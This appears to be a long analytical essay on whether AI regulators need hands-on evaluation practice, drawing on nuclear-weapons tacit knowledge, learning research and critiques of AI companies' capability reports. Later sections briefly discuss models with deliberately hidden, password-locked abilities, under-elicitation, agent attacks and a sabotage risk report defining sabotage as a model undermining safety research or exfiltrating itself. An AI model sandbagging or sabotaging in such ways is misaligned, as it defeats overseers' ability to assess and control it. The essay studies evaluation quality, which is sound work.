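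The US weapons laboratory at Livermore opened in 1952, and its cleared staff could consult everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two devices fizzled, and the first left its test tower standing. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis counts this among the best examples of skilled people failing for lack of tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and had used an unfamiliar material, uranium hydride, in both devices. An experienced team might also have failed with that material.

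The Nth Country Experiment is the most direct challenge to the argument. In the 1960s Livermore chose three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one using only unclassified information. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the aim was to learn whether a few capable newcomers could produce a design credible enough to give a small country real influence abroad. The declassified documents are heavily redacted, but Livermore's experts apparently judged the physicists' design for an implosion bomb to be credible. If so, intelligent novices using published sources could do on paper what designers described as an art. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite similar reports of undergraduates, and of scientists waiting for their security clearance, who drafted roughly feasible designs.

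MacKenzie and Spinardi could reply that the physicists never had to build anything. The Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble after they had a sound design, with castings, crucibles and circuits, which a paper exercise avoids. This reply defends the claim about making bombs better than the claim about judgment, since the novices' choices on paper were apparently good enough to satisfy experts. But the novices were aiming only for a crude bomb that worked, while the interviewees mostly worked on compact warheads that they described as "near the cliff", meaning that a small change could make them fail. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that experience matters less for simple, bulky designs. The parallel in AI would be that an intelligent beginner can spot a crude fault, such as a missing tool, but experience matters more when the evidence is ambiguous.

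### In what sense the world could uninvent the bomb

These difficulties are the basis for the argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. People can store and copy explicit knowledge indefinitely, but skills decay without practice and disappear when the last person who has them dies. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the drawings would remain but nobody would know how to fill in what they left out. A country that wanted the bomb back would face something like the Soviet or British experience again.

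MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify this. Unlike the wartime physicists, later builders would know that a bomb is possible, which would save them from giving up or pursuing too many methods at once. They could also borrow skills from other fields. Engineers in nuclear power stations handle plutonium and uranium, and designers of armour-piercing weapons know how to shape a blast. Someone who had bought the nuclear material might also find a much cruder and quicker route than any government has taken. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that mixing bowls and hand-moulded explosive would do for parts of such a bomb. A later analysis he co-signed put far more weight on the need for people with practical experience.

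Dennis, writing about intelligence work, reaches a similar conclusion. A country without the tacit knowledge will fail more often, spend more and take longer, but this is unlikely to stop a determined programme. He adds that equipment can replace some skills. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to run the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, and now they buy a machine. Iraq's programme suggests a limit to this. Before 1991 it bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software, but it still lacked skilled staff and never settled on a practical design. It also lacked enough enriched uranium, so bad judgment was only one of its problems.

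*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, alongside changes in institutions, materials and the way people talk about the weapons. This is a more cautious use of the idea, in which loss of skill makes rearmament slower and harder but other measures are also needed.

The nuclear history therefore supports the weak form of the argument for practice better than the strong form. People who lacked experience generally succeeded eventually, but they took years, and they could usually run a test at the end to find out whether they had succeeded.

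### The earlier pause in testing

Warhead designers had already gone three years without tests during a voluntary moratorium that began in 1958. Veterans told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the laboratories came to depend on their codes and trust them more in this period, especially after some senior people left. One recalled that "people start[ed] to believe the codes are absolutely true".

When testing resumed, the laboratories checked how boosted weapons aged. These weapons use tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen, which decays over the years, and the codes had to predict how much this would weaken the explosion. An underground test showed that designers had severely underestimated the effect, which put many weapons in doubt. After three years without tests, the designers still knew how to do their jobs, but they had become more confident while nothing was correcting their errors. Nobody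 could have detected this from how the designers felt about their own judgment.

That episode is the best evidence in the nuclear literature that judgment can go wrong without tests, because a test eventually exposed the mistake. It concerns one physical effect, which the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed believed they now understood well. Their codes had also improved enormously by the 1990s. But better codes with realistic graphics might make people overconfident. Designers also admitted that the warheads of the 1950s had been more forgiving than later ones.

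In 1993 Los Alamos marked its fiftieth anniversary by asking 22 leading current and retired members to discuss its future. One predicted that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", particularly if the designs were their own or someone in Washington wanted them certified. The worry was partly about skill and partly about independence. Training would not solve the lack of independence, which is also a problem when a developer evaluates its own AI model.

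### What replaced the explosions

The anthropologist Laura McNamara worked at Los Alamos and studied what its weapons staff lost when nuclear testing ended in 1992. In *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002), she describes the cycle of design and testing as the laboratory's way of training people as well as making weapons. One cycle could take three to five years. Newcomers joined a team of physicists, engineers and machinists who turned a design into a device, chose the measurements and prepared the hole in the Nevada desert. Everyone could then see from the explosion whether the weapon and its designers were any good. The laboratories rarely tested one design often enough for statistics to mean much, so military planners relied on the designers' record of building many different devices that worked.

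In 1995 the Department of Energy, which ran the laboratories, adopted a programme called science-based stockpile stewardship. Scientists simulate explosions on powerful computers and compare the results with data from old tests. They also run small experiments, some without nuclear material and some "subcritical", meaning the nuclear material never starts a self-sustaining chain reaction. Other teams take weapons out of the stockpile and examine their parts for signs of age. By 2006 the programme cost several billion dollars a year.

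Staff told McNamara that the new work had turned them from designers into analysts or "assessors", who decided whether a defect in an old warhead mattered, and some of them resented the change. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) describes senior scientists using simulated testing to train younger ones to maintain devices they could not test. In his account, even deciding to use a new epoxy in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team. The younger scientists also had to make sense of test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s.

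The laboratories had trouble keeping people long enough to pass on their skills. McNamara's later paper, *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), quotes an official commission's finding that Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers between 1993 and 1996 while more than 400 left. Los Alamos responded by archiving drawings, reports and computer files, recording interviews with experts whose knowledge it considered unique, and running formal courses. The commission still criticised the Department of Energy for having no full plan for replacing its experts. McNamara thinks such projects misleadingly treat knowledge as a commodity that a laboratory can store and hand over. In her view, newcomers learned weapons work by becoming members of a community with a shared purpose, and files could not replace that.

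An alternative to relying so heavily on simulation was to keep building the same warheads. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed, was a prominent advocate of this approach. On this view, the laboratories could avoid new tests by remanufacturing thoroughly tested designs to their original specifications and asking experienced designers to judge any small departures.

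The weakness of Kidder's plan is that exact copies are hard to make. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a remark about weapons production that documentation has "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication". They also report that suppliers close, safety rules forbid old materials, and factory workers learn to bridge gaps in the specifications without recording how. Someone then has to decide whether the new part is close enough to the old one. The plan works for as long as there are people who can make that decision, and the dispute was about whether such people would remain.

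### Whether the judgment survived or only went unchecked

MacKenzie and Spinardi ended with a question from a senior figure at Los Alamos. If, twenty years on, an inspection team notices that a stored weapon looks different and asks the laboratory whether it is still safe and would still work, could the team rely on the answer?

According to McNamara's *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, nobody had openly challenged the laboratories' credibility by 2006, although many of the most experienced designers had gone. She called the weapons programmes remarkably healthy. Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories intended to certify without a nuclear test. McNamara concluded that the situation was both more stable and more contested than MacKenzie and Spinardi had imagined.

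That record shows that the institution kept its authority, but it is much weaker evidence that the judgments were correct, because no one can tell a mistaken certificate from a sound one without detonating the weapon. A senior designer whom McNamara calls Robert described the annual certification as "a paper exercise". He said nuclear tests had once shown which designers were good, and asked who would now certify the experts and, later, their replacements.

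The stewardship programme provided some checks. Small experiments can contradict a simulation, and inspections can find a defect that nobody predicted. These test parts of the designers' judgment, but not their judgment of the full explosion, where boosting happens. The laboratories could also have tested younger designers as they tested codes, by asking them to predict the results of old explosions they had not studied. Neither McNamara nor MacKenzie and Spinardi report such a trial. Without one, the years of certification do not show whether judgment survived or drifted, as it did after 1958.

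### From warheads to AI models

Weapons designers judged things they had made, whereas a regulator judges tests that other people have run. Much of the evidence about lost skill concerns castings and detonators, so it has little bearing on whether an official can assess an evaluation report. The closest parallels are the designers who decided whether scratched parts could be used and the assessors who replaced them after 1992. Both groups judged from records, and nobody published how often they were right.

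An AI model is also far easier to retest than a nuclear weapon. A complicated nuclear test could cost tens of millions of dollars and occupy hundreds of people, and after 1992 it was no longer an option. Evaluators can usually rerun a model the next day, and a regulator that doubts a result can ask for a rerun. An official who has lost the skill of judging results, or never had it, can therefore discover a mistake that a warhead assessor could not.

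A nuclear explosion seldom left much doubt about whether the weapon had worked, but a low score on an AI evaluation leaves doubt about what the model can do. For example, the testers whose attacks on an AI agent worked 11% of the time could not have known from that result that other people's attacks would work 81% of the time. A regulator's testing team that never compares its scores with anyone else's could grow as confident as weapons designers did during the 1958 moratorium, even if it runs tests every week.

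Warheads stayed much the same after testing ended, so a designer who had last seen a test in 1992 still knew the weapons in the stockpile a decade later. But AI models and the scaffolds around them change within months. If judgment about them goes stale at a similar pace, a regulator that hires experienced evaluators and then gives them only reports to read would face the weapons laboratories' problem much sooner than the laboratories did.

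## Learning by practice and learning from practitioners

The third premise is that people learn to notice faults in evaluations only by running them. The weapons laboratories' trouble training successors after 1992 seems to support this. But the premise leaves out that earlier recruits had learned from older colleagues as well as from tests. Economists and psychologists have studied how much people learn from doing a task, while Collins and Evans and their critics have studied how much an outsider can learn from the people who do it.

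### Knowing how and learning by doing

The premise rests on a distinction that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) between knowing that something is true, such as that a chess bishop moves diagonally, and knowing how to do something, such as play chess well. Ryle argued against the assumption, held by many philosophers, that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule in their minds and then applying it. Applying a rule is itself something people do well or badly, he replied. If doing it well meant consulting another rule, they would need a further rule for applying that one, and they could never begin.

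A manual therefore cannot contain everything its readers need, because they must already have some skill to use it. Ryle thought people acquire such skill by practice, with the help of criticism and example. He also held that a competent critic of prose, embroidery or experimental technique must have some ability to write, sew or experiment. That is close to the third premise, but it is a philosophical account of what understanding is, which he did not test on any critics. He also required only some ability, which an official might get from running a few simple tests.

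The phrase "learning by doing" owes much of its currency to the economist Kenneth Arrow. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), he proposed that people learn only while trying to solve a problem. Part of his evidence came from aircraft factories, where engineers had noticed that the labour needed for each airframe fell in a regular way as production went on:

hours for the Nth airframe = hours for the first × N^(−1/3)

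If the first airframe takes 100,000 hours, the eighth takes 50,000 and the 64th takes 25,000, because the hours are divided by the cube root of the number built. The factory must build seven more airframes to halve its hours per airframe and another 56 to halve them again. If evaluators learned in the same way, a regulator would gain most from its first few evaluations.

But the formula describes how cheaply a factory makes a product it already knows how to make. A team can become much faster at running evaluations while repeating the same mistake in each one. Arrow thought that people soon stop learning much from repeating the same problem, and that steady improvement requires new problems. His model also assumes that each new machine incorporates everything producers have learned so far, so the firms that buy it benefit from experience they did not have themselves.

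### When experience makes intuition reliable

Long experience can also make people confident without making them accurate. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein the intuition of firefighters and other professionals he admired. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that confidence in a judgment is not a reliable sign that it is accurate. For intuition to deserve trust, the situation must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The outcome can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good play reliably improves a player's chances even though nobody can predict the next card. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise say that learning from experience requires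 immediate, accurate feedback on a predictable task.

Running evaluations meets both conditions for some judgments. When a tool crashes or the software cuts off an instruction, the evaluator can find the error in the transcript, fix it and often see the new score the same day. Someone who compares a model grader's marks with those of experts soon learns which kinds of answer the grader misjudges. These faults recur across models, so evaluators should get better at spotting them with practice.

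Evaluators get much worse feedback on whether they have tried hard enough to elicit a model's abilities. They discover that they under-elicited a model only if somebody later gets more out of it. This may happen quickly when the same team keeps working, as it did for the American and British testers who developed new attacks on an AI agent. It may also happen months later through an outside researcher, or after release through a user. Grading mistakes can take as long to surface. OpenAI reported in 2026 that SWE-bench Verified contained faulty problems its 2024 reviewers had missed.

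Teams often never learn that they stopped an evaluation too early, because nobody tries it again. There seem to be no figures for how often this happens, but a made-up example shows the effect. Suppose a team stops too early in 30 of 100 evaluations, and other people thoroughly retest ten of the 100, chosen at random. The team will hear of about three mistakes. If it assumes that every evaluation it hears nothing about was right, it will believe it was right about 97 times when it was right 70 times.

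In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who hear little about the diseases they failed to detect. An evaluator who reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability similarly gets little feedback if the report is wrong. Weapons designers also had little feedback on their judgements during their first pause in testing.

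The cues are also only partly regular. METR's warning signs, such as a model failing many easy tasks, should apply to most models, but a feel for which scaffold works best may not last, since the best scaffold may change from one model to the next.

Evaluators can get better feedback by practising on password-locked models, because they find out at once whether they have drawn out the hidden ability. A month of this practice might teach them more about when to stop testing than a year of ordinary evaluations, although a deliberately hidden ability may behave differently from one that testers have failed to find.

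### Studying examples instead of solving problems

Psychologists have tested whether beginners learn more from solving problems or from studying solutions. John Sweller and Graham Cooper reported the best-known early experiments in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). Some students solved a series of algebra problems, while others alternated between studying a written solution and solving a similar problem. The students who studied examples needed much less time, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. The benefit did not extend to problems with a different structure. Sweller argued that beginners use so much attention searching for a solution that they have little left for noticing the pattern.

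Barbieri and colleagues (2023) pooled 55 later studies in mathematics and found that worked examples raised results by 0.48 standard deviations on average, so a typical student who used examples would do better than about 68% of the students who did not.

An experiment by van Gog, Kester and Paas (2011) was closer to the work of judging evaluations, because it taught 103 secondary-school students to find faults in electrical circuits, which they had never done before. One group only studied worked examples, another only solved problems, and two did both, one starting with an example and the other with a problem. The students who studied only examples and those who began with an example did better than the rest, with less mental effort. Attempting a problem before seeing an example brought no clear benefit.

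These results contradict the strong form of the premise, at least for beginners in subjects with clear answers. The advantage of examples shrinks as learners improve. Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) found that trade apprentices learned better from examples at first, but better from solving problems once they had more experience. An official new to evaluation might therefore do best to study solved cases first and run tests later.

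Published evaluation reports are poor worked examples because they give the score and leave out the mistakes made along the way. A good worked example would include the transcript, a note on where the tool failed, and the scores before and after the repair. METR, CAISI and OpenAI have published parts of such cases. Even a complete collection would be more limited than an algebra textbook, whose solutions everyone accepts, because there is often no correct answer to how much more a model could have done.

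### From reading papers to doing the work

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans arranged knowledge of a specialist field on a scale. At the bottom is "beer-mat knowledge", the sort of fact a brewer might print on a drinks mat, which people can repeat but can't use. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the scheme, gives the example of someone who knows how a bishop moves but can't play chess. Popular understanding, from magazines and general books, goes deeper and works well enough for settled science. Primary source knowledge comes from reading a field's own papers without contact with the people who write them.

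The two highest levels also require tacit knowledge, and therefore time among specialists. Someone with interactional expertise can discuss the field fluently and follow its judgments but can't do the work, which takes contributory expertise. A reviewer in American Scientist objected that the scheme counts ordinary abilities, such as speaking one's first language, as forms of expertise. The objection doesn't affect the levels that matter to a regulator, from reading papers to running tests.

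Collins and Evans regard primary source knowledge as dangerous because it feels like expertise. They cite the South African president Thabo Mbeki, who read scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals and clinics from using it to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. Most specialists accepted that the drug was effective. According to a summary by Collins and Evans's centre in Cardiff University's *Publications*, Martin Weinel concluded that Mbeki had mistaken the claims of a few mavericks for a serious scientific dispute, with tragic results for tens of thousands of babies. Mbeki may also have had political reasons for his decision, so the case doesn't show how well a careful and impartial reader would have done.

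Collins found a milder example among the physicists who look for gravitational waves. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a paper claiming a link between bursts of gamma rays and the waves he believed he had detected. Collins asked around and found that only he had read it. The physicists had stopped believing Weber, so they ignored the paper. But it looked respectable to an outsider, and in 2015 the automatic screening system of a large online archive of physics papers still accepted it. A regulator who only read AI evaluations would have the same difficulty telling which teams' claims other evaluators had learned to discount.

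### What someone can judge without doing the work

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that a community can't develop its language without practising its craft, but that one of its members can learn the language without practising. Their "strong interactional hypothesis" states that an outsider who has talked with practitioners for long enough could, in principle, match them in any test that uses language alone. Collins and Evans think such a person could also make technical judgments as good as a practitioner's. They call the hypothesis a bold conjecture, meant to encourage attempts to refute it.

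A conversation in 2000 illustrates what they mean. Collins was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had brought unwanted noise down to the level the full detector needed, and that the full detector's 4-kilometre arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for increasing the light inside the instrument, which the full detector would need. It had not. Barish then agreed ("Of course") that some kinds of noise might depend on the set-up.

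Barish did not concede the wider point, because he considered such noise a matter of hard engineering work. Still, Collins, who couldn't have built any part of the detector, had found a condition that Barish's confidence depended on. An official who asked whether a model's reasoning mode was on during a test would be doing something similar. However, Collins was drawing on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist, so a practitioner deserves some of the credit.

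Peer reviewers and managers of large projects also judge work they do not do. Collins and Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, studied two directors of large scientific projects who had practised science but had to make technical decisions in fields where they had never done research. They concluded that the directors relied on interactional expertise and on experience from other fields. The equivalent in AI policy would be an official who has run experiments in another field, or tested medical devices, and has spent a long time talking with AI evaluators.

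### The imitation games

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A judge from a group questions two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to. If judges can't tell them apart, the pretender has probably learned the group's way of talking. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports tests with colour blindness and perfect pitch. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, and judges could not distinguish them from people with normal colour vision. Judges could identify people who pretended to have perfect pitch, which fits the theory because most people rarely talk with anyone who has it.

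Collins then tested himself. One gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and a second answered them, as did Collins. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two chose him as the physicist.

The result is impressive, but Collins and Evans describe its limits. The game excluded mathematics and personal questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove signs of style. Collins had by then spent nearly a decade among these physicists. Nine judges are also too few to rule out a modest difference. If each judge had a 28% chance of identifying him correctly, all nine would fail about 5% of the time.

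Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a second game he organised after losing close contact with the field. It also tested how well different people judged the answers, which is closer to a regulator's job. Nine people answered eight new questions: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work, and Collins. Several sets of markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum total of 32. The table shows the average totals.

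| Who marked the answers | Gravitational-wave physicists | Other physicists in the department | Social scientists who knew Collins's work | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two physicists from another university | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

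Collins separated the specialists' answers from the others at least as sharply as the specialists did. The two social scientists with no background gave everyone about the same mark, and one of the physicists from the other university marked almost at random. In this small test, being close to the field helped a marker more than having a physics degree. Collins's result supports the view that an outsider can learn to judge well without doing the work, but he was only one outsider, and he organised the test and marked his own answers.

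The astronomers' and astrophysicists' results are less encouraging for a regulator that hopes to pick up expertise by attending conferences. The best of the group had been to seminars by gravitational-wave physicists, read their papers for review and policy committees, and worked in experimental astronomy. Yet when the specialists marked the answers on a scale where two points meant "unconvincing", the group averaged 2.4 points per question, against 2.1 for the social scientists.

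Collins also found that his expertise had faded. He had marked the physicists down on a question about why a future detector should be built underground, because he was sure they were wrong. In fact, the accepted explanation had changed over the previous ten years and he had missed it. He thought a short conversation could repair a gap like that, but he expected to need years to recover his knowledge of the physicists themselves, which he had once used to decide how seriously to take a claim. In two days of emails about a possible detection, he counted 45 writers and knew roughly 20 of them. He estimated that he would have known 40 a few years earlier.

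### Objections to the games

The psychologists Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) changed the game's design in *The Modified Imitation Game* to measure the judges more carefully. In the usual game, each judge invents the questions, so some pretenders get harder questions than others. An earlier study of blindness had also let people take several roles and then treated their results as independent. Arsal and colleagues instead asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a busy street, once truthfully and once while pretending to be in the other group. They then asked 221 judges which descriptions were genuine.

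The judges included 46 blind people, 39 sighted professionals who teach blind people to get around, and 136 sighted people with little contact with blind people. The teachers, who had an average of 13 years in the job, are the closest parallel to a regulator's staff who spend years among evaluators. On descriptions of crossing the street blind, the blind judges had a sensitivity score of 0.94, the teachers 0.68 and the other sighted judges 0.44. With no bias towards either answer, judges with these scores would be right about 68%, 63% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

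We would expect this order if long contact teaches a good deal and personal experience teaches more. But the difference between the teachers and the other sighted judges could be due to chance, so the evidence that contact helped is weaker than the study's summary suggests. The genuine descriptions by blind people were also nearly twice as long as the imitations, which may have given judges an easy clue. In the reverse task, sighted judges did better than chance at spotting blind people who pretended to see, whereas blind pretenders had done well in earlier games.

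Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima made a more basic objection. They argued that nobody has shown a single case of expertise gained by talk alone. Collins had visited laboratories and watched people work, and in their view deep understanding depends on practice. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) replied that being close to the work helps people learn its language faster but isn't necessary. They pointed to their own game with people who had lost their sight early in life, one of whom gave a convincing answer about how well a line judge could see whether a tennis ball had landed a millimetre out.

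Collins also recalled persuading Sanders that stray light was not causing the noise in a Japanese detector. Collins told him that engineers could shake the tube around the beam without changing the output. Sanders changed his mind without doing this test himself, but the argument depended on someone having done it.

The dispute matters less for AI evaluation than for physics, because an official can easily watch evaluators work and read their transcripts with them instead of relying on talk alone. How long such learning takes matters more to a regulator. *Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* argues that humanities scholars who join laboratories to raise ethical and social questions do not acquire interactional expertise, though they learn enough to hold a conversation and ask useful questions. Another critique, *On interactional expertise*, warns that Collins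 weakens the idea by placing sociologists, journalists, activists and some science administrators in one category. Both objections suggest caution about calling an official an expert after a short placement.

### What three regulators could catch

Nobody has compared regulators with different amounts of practice, so what follows is inference from these studies and from the faults auditors have found.

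A regulator that only reads reports has primary source knowledge. It could catch an outdated model, a small number of tasks or attempts, and a claim much broader than the test behind it. If it also had the tasks and scoring rules, it could catch a test that gives credit for empty replies, as τ-bench did. It would have trouble knowing which omissions matter. A report that leaves out the token limit may look as incomplete as one that leaves out the name of the testing software, though the token limit is usually far more important. The regulator also could not know whether other evaluators trusted a team's statement that it had tried everything reasonable.

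If the regulator's staff spent a year among evaluators without running tests, they would probably fall short of interactional expertise, since Collins needed much longer. A year might teach them more in AI evaluation than it would in physics, because the field is younger and much of its evidence is plain text. They could learn which settings matter for current models and ask a developer the equivalent of Collins's question about power recycling. By reading transcripts beside experienced colleagues, they could also learn to sense when a model had given up too early. They would be less likely to notice faults that the evaluators themselves had missed, such as the leaked test examples in TAU-bench's scaffold. They might also adopt the evaluators' shared habits, and their knowledge would start to go out of date once they left.

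Staff who run tests would see some things that other staff could not. They could notice suspiciously good results in trial runs, as the CVE-Bench team did, and they would see how much a score changes when they alter a prompt or a tool. They would get quick feedback, which people learn from best, on crashes, bugs and refusals. They would get little feedback on whether they had stopped testing too early, unless they compared results with other teams or practised on models with known hidden abilities.

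Part of the third regulator's advantage does not depend on skill, because the score from a rerun is evidence whether or not the staff have good intuition. A regulator could also pay someone else to do the rerun. Its staff could still learn from the result if they wrote down their predictions beforehand, because they would promptly find out whether they had been right.

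## What readers of evaluation reports catch and miss

The fourth premise is that reviewing other people's reports is not the kind of practice that teaches someone to judge evaluations. This would be easy to defend if readers usually missed the reports' faults. Some evidence on whether they do comes from a few people who have publicly judged AI developers' reports and explained how, and from medical journals that have planted errors in papers to test their reviewers.

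### Missing comparisons in published reports

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. The company rated the model's risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "medium" because it could help experts plan an attack. A "high" rating would have meant that the model could help a novice, and OpenAI's voluntary rules would then have required extra safeguards before release. OpenAI argued that a novice would also need hands-on laboratory skills, which the model could not replace. It had not finished its laboratory study of this question, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests.

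In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), Luca Righetti checked whether those tests supported the claim. He reasoned that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. In ProtocolQA, one of the tests, the model has to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported 74.5% for a near-final version and 81% for the final one, but gave no human score. Righetti found that the test's creators had reported a score of about 79% for experts using Google, so the model had done about as well as the experts.

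The consultancy Gryphon wrote another of the tests, which covered unpublished know-how for making pathogens. OpenAI said that o1-preview "non-trivially outperformed" the older GPT-4o, but its graph showed scores of 69.1% for o1-preview and 66.7% for GPT-4o. OpenAI published no expert score, no sample question and no result for the finished model. Righetti pointed out that only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, a popular benchmark, were free of errors. If Gryphon's test had similar faults, 69% might already be an expert-level score.

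On the remaining test, about copying and joining pieces of DNA, the model scored 39.4%, compared with 60% for experts and 20% for random guessing. Righetti accepted that this was a real gap but suspected it might close if the model had the specialised software the experts used. The US AI Safety Institute had tried something similar, and found that tools including DNA software improved models' results on another biology task but had "no clear effect" on this one. Righetti reported this himself and still thought a better set-up might work, which nobody can settle by reading.

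He also noticed that four of the five results OpenAI reported on this test were 39.4%, although the test had only 41 questions. No whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives 39.4%, since 16 gives 39.0% and 17 gives 41.5%. OpenAI may have averaged several attempts or used a different number of questions, which anyone with the raw results could check in minutes.

Righetti worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded two of the three tests, and his post mentions no evaluations that he had run himself. He was therefore a reader, but one who knew where to look for the missing expert score. Nobody answered for OpenAI in the discussion below his post, but the creator of another biology test joined in. Righetti had cited that test as further evidence, because o1-preview scored 36% on it and experts an estimated 38%. Its creator, who had run the test himself, explained that for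 lack of money he had used graduate students as his experts, while ProtocolQA used PhD-level scientists. This made the 38% a weaker comparison.

OpenAI later wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless stand-in tasks. We can't credit Righetti with this, because the system card had already mentioned the unfinished laboratory study.

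In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, found the same kind of gap at three companies. His essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and that OpenAI called the fourth nearly saturated. OpenAI still said its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices, and did not explain how it knew. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human comparison. None of the companies made clear which biology results would have changed its conclusion.

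Righetti and Stein-Perlman were both asking what score would have led the company to the opposite conclusion. Asking that takes some understanding of what a safety argument needs, but Righetti put the requirement into one sentence, and an official who has never run a test could apply it to the next system card.

### Comparing one document with another

Some of Stein-Perlman's best catches came from reading several documents side by side. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, which exceeds Anthropic's score for that model by ten times the difference Anthropic reported between the two models.

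He did the same with hacking tests. Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already broken into two of the three, so Opus 4's results must have been high. Anthropic had also said in its Sonnet 3.7 report that one biology benchmark was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report it said only that the models were below the threshold, which would not have seemed odd to a reader without the earlier report.

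An experienced tester can make this kind of comparison too. Anthropic had reported that 0 of 16 surveyed employees believed Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that, according to the model's system card, three employees had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. Anyone who read both Anthropic's report and the system card could have found the discrepancy.

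A reader who finds two conflicting numbers may still not know why they conflict. Anthropic had attributed the RE-Bench difference to "internal infrastructural differences" and said the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was poor. But he admitted in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he hadn't investigated it. If the two teams had only scored the tasks differently, his criticism would be much weaker.

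The earlier post also shows that he relied on people as well as documents. DeepMind's report did not give the number of attempts in its hacking tests, but he had heard that it was at least ten. He thought it was unreasonable for Anthropic to count only one attempt on a programming test, but added that a reasonable person at the company disagreed and that he could not yet restate their argument to their satisfaction. He republished the 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong and commented there that some experts already knew about the faults but nobody else had written them up. Practitioners share this kind of knowledge with each other, and a regulator could get it by talking to them. He reports no tests of his own in his posts.

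Stein-Perlman's most dramatic example came from people who ran tests themselves. Meta had concluded from low scores that its models were far from dangerous at hacking. When other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Meta later listed the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation, so a reader could have suspected the fault but not known how large it was.

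No company appears to have answered him directly. A few months later he noted, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. This doesn't prove he was right about the earlier models, since the newer ones were more capable.

### What experienced testers did with a developer's report

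In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own against people's interests, for example by spoiling safety research or copying itself out of the company, and so contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument.

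METR's staff had access to much more material than the public did. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), they received the unredacted text, a draft review by another Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. They agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low and that Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions.

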